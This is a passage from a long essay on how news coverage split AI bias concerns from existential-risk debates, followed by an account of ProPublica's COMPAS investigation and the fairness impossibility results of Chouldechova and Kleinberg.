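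### Attempts to rejoin them in 2026

Several books published in 2026 present themselves as a way out of the quarrel, and most offer a similar one. In *What If We Got AI Right?*, Drage (2026) argues that an obsession with utopia and apocalypse prevents change in an industry with real problems, and brings feminism, reparative justice and climate politics into the discussion. Dignum, who had reviewed Christian and Crawford five years earlier, published *The AI Paradox*. The Nation (2026) thought her well placed to offer calm guidance in a debate that resembled a quarrel between priests. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) reviewed another new book that offers an alternative to both extremes, and concluded that the alternative would require limits on the industry's power.

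In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow asks whether people will use machines or serve them. ICWA's *Who serves whom?* takes its title from the same question. A "reverse centaur" is a person who works as a machine's assistant, like Crawford's warehouse workers. Doctorow is cynical about the AI safety movement, but *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review by a reader who had just finished a safety course, argues that the book belongs in the field. The review also disputes Doctorow's suggestion that AI companies invented the risks.

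The journalist Garrison Lovely also tried to join the subjects, with a left-wing case for taking the most extreme risks seriously. His *Obsolete* is about an industry racing to replace human workers. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lovely said he was writing both for sceptics and people on the left and for those who already work on AI risk. He quoted a sceptical friend who distrusts AI companies and said the book had drawn them into a vision they had long kept at a distance, though he acknowledged that his early reviewers were people he knew. Christian asked readers to see that biased software and runaway machines share a technical fault, whereas Lovely starts from a distrust of the companies that build them.

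## How newspapers and magazines divided the subject

In 2016, the year Christian began his book, two well-known researchers argued in the press that fear of runaway machines was mistaken. Crawford thought it distracted from discrimination. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the fear came far too early. Both named Bostrom but criticized him for different reasons.

### Two arguments against Bostrom

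Crawford's essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* appeared in the New York Times in June 2016. She began with the warnings of Bostrom and the businessman Elon Musk, which she said had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and called this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI already in use. Most of her examples were products that failed for some customers. Nikon's cameras had read Asian people's eyes as blinking, Hewlett-Packard's webcams had trouble with dark skin, and Google's photo software had made the labelling error that Russell and Christian later wrote about. Her gravest example was software that scores defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had investigated the month before.

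Crawford attributed the camera and labelling errors to unrepresentative data, whereas Russell later blamed the Google error on a badly specified objective. The explanations are compatible, so writers could use the same incident either to separate the subjects or to join them.

The examples show that systems in use treated people unequally, but not that worry about superintelligence had kept anyone from fixing those systems. Crawford would have needed an example of a funder, an editor or a researcher who had chosen one subject at the expense of the other to show that.

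She ended her essay by writing that the loudest of the people worrying were affluent white men, and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already faced bias were under threat now. This moved the argument from what the priorities should be to who had been setting them. That is a good reason to look at who sits on panels and grant committees, though a belief isn't false because rich people hold it. The blog Boing Boing shared the essay and complained more bluntly that "hypothetical science fiction disasters" drew attention away from what software was already doing.

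In October Crawford made the same charge about scientific research. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature*, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems.

Etzioni's objection concerned when superintelligence would arrive. In March 2016, on his behalf, the main American association for AI research gave 193 of its fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked them only when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he combined the last two groups and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not think superintelligent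 AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had, in an earlier survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". They added that Etzioni could as honestly have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

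Etzioni's critics were right on the main point. He asked fellows when they expected superintelligence, but his headline was about the probability of a disaster. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2060 would have ticked the same box whether they thought it harmless or thought it had an even chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's question was better, but "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction, so it doesn't measure belief in existential risk very exactly either.

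Etzioni contrasted a philosopher with the people who build AI, and distant harms with near benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. He kept to that position that autumn in a Scientific American interview, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. In a response printed under his critics' reply, he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed with the critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

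Etzioni had wanted to replace a philosopher's sample with a better one, but the dispute over whom to survey continued. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, and 2,778 people took part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list still left out the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and so missed a whole community of experts.

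### Two camps become a news story

In 2022 Vox described the disagreement as one between "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other". One camp was the teams who study the moral problems of AI systems, and the other was the teams who worry that our methods of oversight will stop working as systems grow more powerful. Vox noted that fewer AI laboratories had teams of the second kind. Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022) reprints part of the article.

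Vox's evidence was the existence of the teams and what their members thought of each other, which is decent evidence for a quarrel. The article came out after the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's much-reported departure from Google in 2020, but before ChatGPT and a few months before Aaronson spoke of two communities that despised each other. The press boom of 2023 therefore can't have started the hostility. The article drew a sharper line than Christian had, because it used "alignment" only for the control of more powerful systems, while Christian's readers had learned to apply the word to a biased hiring program as well.

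The boom brought stronger versions of both positions. At the end of March 2023, in the week of the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky published an article in *Time*. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little, and he wanted an indefinite halt everywhere. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) quoted his remark that this might mean destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was weighing extinction against everything else, including the risk of war between states, and left present-day bias out of the calculation. He argued that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human machine care about people, and that nobody would get a second try. The airstrike will seem less shocking to readers who accept both premises, but the article offers no survey, experiment or other data to readers who doubt either one.

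Several reporters then wrote guides to the factions for newcomers. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* said that "AI safety" used to refer to practical matters, such as making sure self-driving cars don't crash, and had more recently become the name of a field that tries to make AI systems obey their programmers' intentions. That is a fair description of the change in usage, though Amodei and colleagues had treated both meanings together in 2016. A reader who learned the term from the guide could reasonably conclude that the field no longer covered self-driving cars. The guide also warned that the groups were fairly fluid and that insiders disagreed about basic definitions.

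### *Nature* and its critics

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered the letter and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in May. They thought the public should recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to problems that experts had been describing for years. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in the journal Nature, made a similar argument at the end of June.

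The *Nature* editorial contrasted the risk of extinction with biased decisions, lost jobs, misinformation, and autocratic states' use of face recognition to track and oppress people. It compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and said that debates about the other harms were being "starved of oxygen". It argued that such talk could do damage in two ways. First, the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings the industry investment and weakens the case for regulation. Second, company executives and technologists, a rather uniform group, come to dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, told *Nature* that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation", which is close to how sociologists define boundary work.

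The editors' evidence included well-documented harms and conversations with researchers and ethicists who were frustrated by the doomsday talk. They could also point to the British government, which on 7 June had invoked AI's potential existential danger when it announced a safety summit. They had no measurement of how much attention either subject was getting.

Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial three weeks later in *Nature and the Machines*. The philosopher Huw Price is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the historian Matthew Connelly was its director at the time, so the editorial had in effect called their subject unconstructive. They were also answering a July *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk".

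They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also saw the risks as connected. If programs that addict people to their phones are worsening mental health, every other threat becomes harder to deal with. And people notice some near-term dangers, such as the use of language models to develop weapons, only when they follow the latest systems closely.

Their second argument was that some mistakes do much more harm than others. A hospital sends many healthy people with mild chest pain for tests, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than wasting a test. A criminal court, by contrast, lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If L is the loss from a disaster and c is the loss from taking a precaution, the precaution is worth taking when the probability p of the disaster satisfies pL > c. The threshold probability, c/L, shrinks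 as L grows. Seven people died on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals, and human extinction would kill more than a billion times as many.

Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation as a rough standard. At 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. Without claiming that AI fails this standard, they argued that the editors could not know it passes, given that some of the field's leading scientists thought otherwise, and so had no grounds to dismiss the risk as a fearmongering narrative.

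That argument seems right about the dismissal but less helpful about what to do next. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction to one part in 10 million, so the standard is a reason for an editor not to rule the danger out, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on it. The argument also doesn't answer *Nature*'s point about power, because companies might profit from talk of extinction even if the risk were real. The two subjects may well compete for limited sessions at a summit or space on a newspaper's front page, even though a person can easily worry about both.

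Other writers argued against the division. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* in August, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that taking doomsday seriously was no reason to stop talking about present harms. Toner and Arnold made a more tactical case, summarised in CSET's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground or Be Swept Aside*. They wrote that while "doomers" and "ethicists" attacked each other, technology companies and investors were preparing to oppose any controls. They listed measures that both groups could support, such as independent audits, disclosure and more expertise in government. By contrast, an essay in *Scientific American* accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

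Most of the people who argued for or against dividing the subject in these pieces were researchers. Crawford, Calo, Etzioni, Dafoe, Russell, Yudkowsky, Mittelstadt, Wachter, Price and Connelly all studied technology or its risks for a living. Staff journalists named the two camps and compiled the guides, but the press mostly gave the camps a larger audience for their arguments.

Journalists have since divided the subject in other ways. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) added a third group, which talks about business and national security. After OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* described a struggle between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) uses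 the same division to explain how Anthropic differs from OpenAI. An ethics researcher who studies welfare software had a side in the older division but has no obvious place in this one.

### What the counts found

These few articles were chosen from many thousands because they took positions. Researchers who have done quantitative analysis of whole collections of news articles have found much calmer coverage.

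In the best-known early study of AI coverage, published in 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz tracked keywords and measures of optimism and pessimism across 30 years of *The New York Times*. The tone was optimistic throughout, according to the summary in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024). In the later years, worries about losing control of AI, ethics and work grew, as did hopes for health care and education. The fears that Crawford and Bostrom represented were therefore rising together in the newspaper that printed Crawford's essay. However, the study covered only one newspaper and came out long before ChatGPT.

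*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared articles mentioning AI from the six months before ChatGPT's release with those from the six months after. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and used a program to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI describes, which linguists call a semantic frame. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", for example, the word "warning" marks a warning situation, with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. A semantic frame is smaller than a frame in the sense used so far, but counting semantic frames showed which kinds of language had become more common.

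Coverage rose from 132 articles a month to 842. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other frames. The researchers also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other judged it to be the source in 31% and 67.5%.

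Much of the new alarm was about ordinary crime and misconduct, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. Mentions of AI's dangers that named no particular harm also roughly doubled. But the share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9%. If coverage had turned towards superintelligence, that share should have risen. This evidence is imperfect, because a writer can discuss extinction without using the term, and the period studied ended on 31 May 2023, a month before *Nature*'s editorial.

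Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, come closest to measuring the competition that *Nature* complained of. They collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 and could read 42,853 of them. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to pick out the articles that reported a negative effect of AI, summarise the effects and sort them by type. That left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. One article can report several types of risk, so the shares of articles reporting each type add up to more than 100%.

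| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation, weaker journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, explicit deepfakes, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI | 7.2% |
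| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice the share of existential risk. In the full set of 42,853 articles, existential risk appeared in just under 3%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), and European outlets more than North American ones (9.0% against 6.7%). The minerals and energy that AI consumes, the subject that opens Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, got the least attention.

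The sorting was rough, with GPT-4o scoring 0.60 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy when tested on a sample that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. The team therefore reported only the six types for which the model found at least 70% of the true cases, and for some of these only about 65% of the cases it labelled were correct. Missed cases and wrong labels partly cancel in a total, so a type with exactly those rates would come out at 0.70/0.65, or about 1.08 times its real size. Errors of that size would not turn 7% into a majority. How the types are defined matters more, since instructions for biological weapons count as content safety here, although the AI safety community would certainly count them as AI safety.

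Xian and colleagues analysed 24,827 articles about generative AI published between January 2018 and November 2023. A program grouped the articles into 100 clusters, and two researchers then labelled each cluster. The main topics were business, corporate development, education, and regulation and security. The tone was mostly neutral to positive, but neutral to negative for regulation and security. Such totals include a lot of routine material. In this sample, 3,076 items came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute company announcements, and 128 came from *The New York Times*.

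More recently, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined topic modelling of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with interviews of 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that people argue about how developers make AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how to use it morally. The moral debate is mainly about whether to slow down or speed up, which resembles the division in Vox's 2026 article more than the one in its 2022 article. Anthis and colleagues also mention a study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, who proposed four main stories in AI news, twice as many as a two-camp account includes: existential risk, acceleration, immediate risks to society, and balancing the risks.

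### How a small share could still fill the debate

The claim that extinction crowded out every other concern about AI looks false for the general press. Existential risk appeared in 7% of articles about AI's harms. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focused more on present and tangible risks than on what public figures said about superintelligence, and they cite earlier work that reached a similar view. *Nature* and the many ethics researchers who felt surrounded by talk of existential risk may have been wrong about how common it was.

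One reason it might have seemed true to researchers is that overall coverage of AI grew. In the sample of Ryazanov and colleagues, the share of articles about general AI stayed at 1.9%, but their number rose from 15 in the six months before ChatGPT to 100 in the six months after. Someone who noticed every such article would have seen more than six times as many. Articles about bias may have multiplied too, but a specialist in bias was used to seeing those.

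Another reason is where the articles appeared. A count treats an essay in *Nature* and a short item on a local site equally, but researchers don't give them equal attention. Suppose researchers give each article on existential risk w times the attention they give any other article about AI's harms. If articles on existential risk make up a share s of the total, they receive ws/(ws + 1 − s) of that attention. With s at 7.24% and w at 5, this is 28%. For them to receive half, w would have to be about 13. It is easy to believe that Yudkowsky's article in *Time* received that much attention, but not that a typical news item did if it mentioned the end of humanity only several paragraphs in.

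The large counts can't determine w, and they have the poorest coverage of the publications where it would be highest. Ryazanov and colleagues dropped *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* because readers have to pay for them. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had listed, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. They also excluded sites that a media-rating service classes as pro-science, a category that presumably includes *Nature*. Much of the argument between the two communities took place in publications that the counts largely miss.

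A few scholars and reporters also account for much of the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues describe an earlier study of British and American coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space. In another study, one reporter, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of the 3,098 articles. In Ryazanov and colleagues' own data, quotations and people in leadership positions became more prominent after ChatGPT. When Hinton or Musk warns of extinction, colleagues, ministers and other reporters respond, and one interview leads to a week of discussion. Price and Connelly observed that by July 2023 the question had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. For an ethics researcher hoping to influence a summit, that would matter far more than what the average news site was printing.

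So the complaint about lost attention doesn't describe the news well, though it may accurately describe the places where researchers compete for influence. The counts are compatible with that reading but don't confirm it. Confirming it would require measuring prominence, for instance by recording which articles officials cited, which ones researchers shared, and which ones led the front page.

Even a perfect measure of prominence would be weak evidence of how coverage affects research. No study of this kind tracks whether scientists change research problems after reading an article. Researchers may also influence coverage, since reporters get many of their stories from them. A rise in danger-related coverage might follow a rise in worry at the laboratories, or ChatGPT could have caused both.

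## ProPublica's "Machine Bias" and the mathematics of fairness

The evidence that ProPublica's "Machine Bias" affected research is stronger than counts of news coverage. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that a program many American courts relied on was biased against Black defendants. Within months, several groups of computer scientists and statisticians had written papers on the problem. Some used ProPublica's data, and one researcher told ProPublica how he had come to work on the problem.

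### The investigation

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, and a friend had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. A program called COMPAS rated Borden a high risk for committing another crime and Prater a low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

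COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, turned 137 answers, some from the defendant and some from criminal records, into scores from 1 to 10. None of the questions was about race, though one asked whether a parent had ever been to jail. Judges in Broward County, where Borden lived, saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and judges elsewhere saw them at sentencing. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had a plea deal for a year in jail for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. After reading his scores, the judge threw out the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. After an appeal, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said it would probably have been that length without COMPAS.

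Anecdotes like these can't establish bias, so the reporters tested the scores on thousands of people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. They used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in about 4% of a sample of matches. They defined recidivism, or reoffending, as a new arrest within two years, and counted both medium and high scores (5 to 10) as "higher risk". After removing people whose follow-up records were too short, they had 7,214 defendants of all races. The table covers the Black and white defendants among them.

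| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher score. For Black defendants, it was 805 out of 1,795. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people who had received a low score. The positive predictive value is the share of people with higher scores whom the police later arrested.

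Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher risk score. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, the reporters still found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that COMPAS was racially neutral because about 60% of the people with higher scores were arrested again, whether they were Black or white (the last row of the table). Statisticians call this property predictive parity. Anthony Flores and two colleagues defended COMPAS with a related criterion, calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same chance of rearrest in both groups.

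This is a serious defence, because if a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for white defendants and a 40% risk for Black ones, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently by race.

ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same false alarms by different totals. ProPublica calculated the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher score, while Northpointe calculated the share of people with a higher score who were rearrested. The legal scholar Hamilton (2019) later examined how each side's choice of measure shaped the dispute.

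### Why both sides could be right

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Chouldechova (2017) showed that when two groups have different base rates, a score with predictive parity must have different error rates for the two groups. The base rate, p, is the share of a group whom the police rearrest.

Take a group of N people. Np of them are rearrested, and the score correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of these, which makes Np(1 − FNR) correct warnings. A share PPV of all warnings is correct and a share 1 − PPV is false, so for every correct warning there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. The number of false warnings is therefore Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people with no new arrest gives

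FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people are rearrested and the score flags 325 of them. Because only 60% of the people it flags are rearrested, it must also flag about 217 of the other 500, for an FPR of about 43%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.4, and the score flags 260 of the 400 people who are rearrested and about 173 of the other 600, for an FPR of about 29%. The PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

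In Broward County, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Northpointe was right that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, and ProPublica was right that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to be labeled high risk than white defendants who did not.

Different base rates explain much of the gap in false positive rates, but not all of it. COMPAS also missed a far larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones, which the mathematics did not require. If it had missed 28% of white reoffenders, as it did of Black ones, and kept the same PPV, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%, still well below the 45% for Black defendants.

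Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates would affect sentences under a simple rule. Suppose a court gives everyone with a higher score the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among defendants who never reoffend, the average sentences for Black and white defendants would then differ by the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference between the two groups' false positive rates. If the longest sentence were ten months and the shortest were zero, the Broward figures would give a difference of about two months.

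A court could reduce the disparity, but doing so would have drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while holding PPV equal could mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Using a different cut-off for each race would be less harmful. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that she reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. A high-risk score would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending depending on the defendant's race, which is what Northpointe had set out to avoid.

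### A more general proof

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability, with no cut-off at all. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
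- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly.

The reason takes only a few lines. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who don't. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so each group satisfies

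p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x + y) = y.

If two different values of p both satisfy this equation, then y and 1 − x + y must both be zero, so x = 1. This means that everyone who reoffends scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so relaxing each condition slightly doesn't resolve the conflict. Getting rid of the software doesn't resolve it either, because the theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates. It applies whenever the two groups reoffend at different rates and nobody can predict perfectly who will. The theorem doesn't determine which condition a court should give up.

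### How the article reached researchers

Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ProPublica how he first reacted to the COMPAS dispute: "We thought, can we fix it?" He and his two co-authors downloaded the reporters' data, found that they couldn't, and proved why. This account of ProPublica's influence comes from ProPublica itself, but the paper supports it. The paper uses the COMPAS dispute as its first example and restates the two sides' positions as formal conditions. Its other examples are online advertising and medical tests, so the theorem didn't depend on the COMPAS dispute, although the dispute prompted the work.

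Chouldechova's paper draws just as clearly on ProPublica's investigation. It opens with the investigation and bases its empirical results on the data that ProPublica released. But she warned against abandoning statistical tools "on the basis of negative headlines", because these tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgment.

A group at Stanford also concluded that the definitions of fairness were incompatible, and presented this finding in The Washington Post (2016) that October. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had already mentioned the dispute in a ruling that allowed judges to keep using COMPAS in sentencing. A technical paper, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), used the Broward records to estimate the trade-offs of imposing fairness rules on release decisions.

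These papers followed the article, cited it and used its data, and a leading researcher described being drawn in by the dispute. Few popular accounts of AI have left such good evidence of influence. It is harder to judge what would have happened without the article.

ProPublica counted four groups that had independently found the conflict. The fourth was evidently Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, though their paper credits the incompatibility result to Kleinberg and colleagues. Their own contribution was a definition, which they called equalized odds. If Y is the true outcome, Ŷ the prediction and A the person's group, it requires

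Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1,

so that false positive and false negative rates are the same in both groups. That is the standard by which ProPublica had found COMPAS wanting. They also showed how to adjust an existing system to meet the standard without retraining it.

Hardt and colleagues probably did not get this idea from ProPublica. They cited White House reports on big data and discrimination as motivation, and tested the idea on credit scores. They presented the paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference since renamed NeurIPS, where submissions closed on 20 May, three days before *Machine Bias* appeared (*Call for Papers*, 2016). The posted version dates from October, so they may have revised the paper after submitting it, but the central definition was very likely in the submission.

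Researchers in criminology had compared error rates by race before ProPublica did. ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study of a different risk score by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who found that the score wrongly put 42.7% of Black residents of a work-release programme in the high-risk group, against 27.7% of white residents. That study examined 532 men and attracted far less attention than ProPublica's article.

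### Fairness research before 2016

Computer scientists had been working on discrimination for years. In a 2008 paper, Pedreshi and colleagues looked for discriminatory rules in data. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, including Hardt, proposed that a fair system should treat similar people similarly. Their approach requires a measure of the distance between any two people for the task at hand, and people a small distance apart must have nearly the same chance of each outcome. Hardt and colleagues later acknowledged that the difficulty is finding a suitable measure.

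Dwork and her colleagues had also criticised demographic parity, the rule that a system should approve the same percentage of each group. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. Researchers therefore had competing definitions of fairness and were debating their faults before COMPAS became widely known.

Fairness researchers held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning in 2014. The conference now called FAccT grew out of that community and first met in 2018, under the name FAT\*. ProPublica published "Machine Bias" between the two events. The article may have brought people and urgency to the conference, but a field that already had its own workshops could well have founded one without it.

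Criminal justice was prominent at that first conference. One tutorial covered what detention before trial does to people, which comparisons of error rates cannot measure. It featured Terrence Wilkerson, who had spent ten months in New York's Rikers Island jail and then pleaded guilty to a robbery he says he did not commit. After another arrest 17 years later, an algorithm assessed his risk.

Influence also ran from research to journalism, and "Machine Bias" is better described as one stage in an exchange between the two than as its start. In The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), Julia Angwin recalls first learning about risk scores in 2014 from a short paper by researchers at the institute Data & Society. She decided to test one, and the investigation took two years. O'Neil had reached the same subject separately. The day after the article appeared,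 she noted in *ProPublica report* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe, that her forthcoming *Weapons of Math Destruction* featured the same class of models.

### The dataset and its faults

The reporters published their data along with the story, and the data may have influenced research more than the story did. Anyone with a new method for making predictions fairer could now test it on records of real defendants. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina et al., 2022) examined 558 papers on fairness from major conferences and specialist workshops between 2014 and June 2021, and found the COMPAS data in 81 of them, about one in seven. Only Adult, a set of American census records from 1994 that researchers use to predict income, appeared in more papers, with 118. German Credit was third with 35, and more than 100 datasets appeared only once.

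Legal scholars also worked with the records. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used them to study Hispanic defendants, whom the debate over Black and white error rates had largely left out.

Researchers used the data so heavily that it became a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods, though nobody had designed it for that. Matias Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that many researchers had used the files without checking how ProPublica had processed them. ProPublica's reporters had written in their earlier *Technical Response to Northpointe* that their analysis of two-year outcomes included only people with two years of records. But they had also kept people with less than two years of records if the police had rearrested them, which made reoffending look more common than it was.

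The surplus of recidivists doesn't change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people with no new arrest. It does inflate the positive predictive value (PPV), because extra recidivists make more of the warnings look correct. The mistake therefore does little damage to ProPublica's main finding and more to studies that used the base rate or the PPV without correcting it.

A deeper problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova pointed out that, according to FBI figures, police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people counted as "not rearrested" must have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the base rates and both kinds of error rate are wrong by unknown amounts, and no statistical adjustment can fix this without better information about who committed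 crimes.

In 2021 Bao and colleagues extended this criticism to the field's research habits. According to *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), they argued that researchers were using criminal-justice data for purely technical comparisons, and that readers could mistake the results for advice about courts. They also found faults in how the data record race and in how people came to be included. *Beyond Incompatibility* accepts these objections but still runs experiments on COMPAS, because it improves a method that earlier researchers had tested there. Researchers can keep using a benchmark after losing confidence in it because they need to compare new results with old ones.

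Models trained on the COMPAS data may also be less stable than many papers suggest. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that each group's error rates varied radically from one model to another. When many models were averaged, the gap in false positive rates between groups was only about 2 to 3 percentage points, much smaller than other papers had reported. This doesn't overturn ProPublica's result, which concerned the scores that Northpointe's software had actually given to defendants. It does cast doubt on papers that reported finding and fixing unfairness after training only a few models on the same records. A small gap in false positive rates also doesn't make a model fair by every measure. By Chouldechova's equation, groups with different base rates and nearly equal false positive rates must differ in PPV or FNR.

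### Did the article narrow the field?

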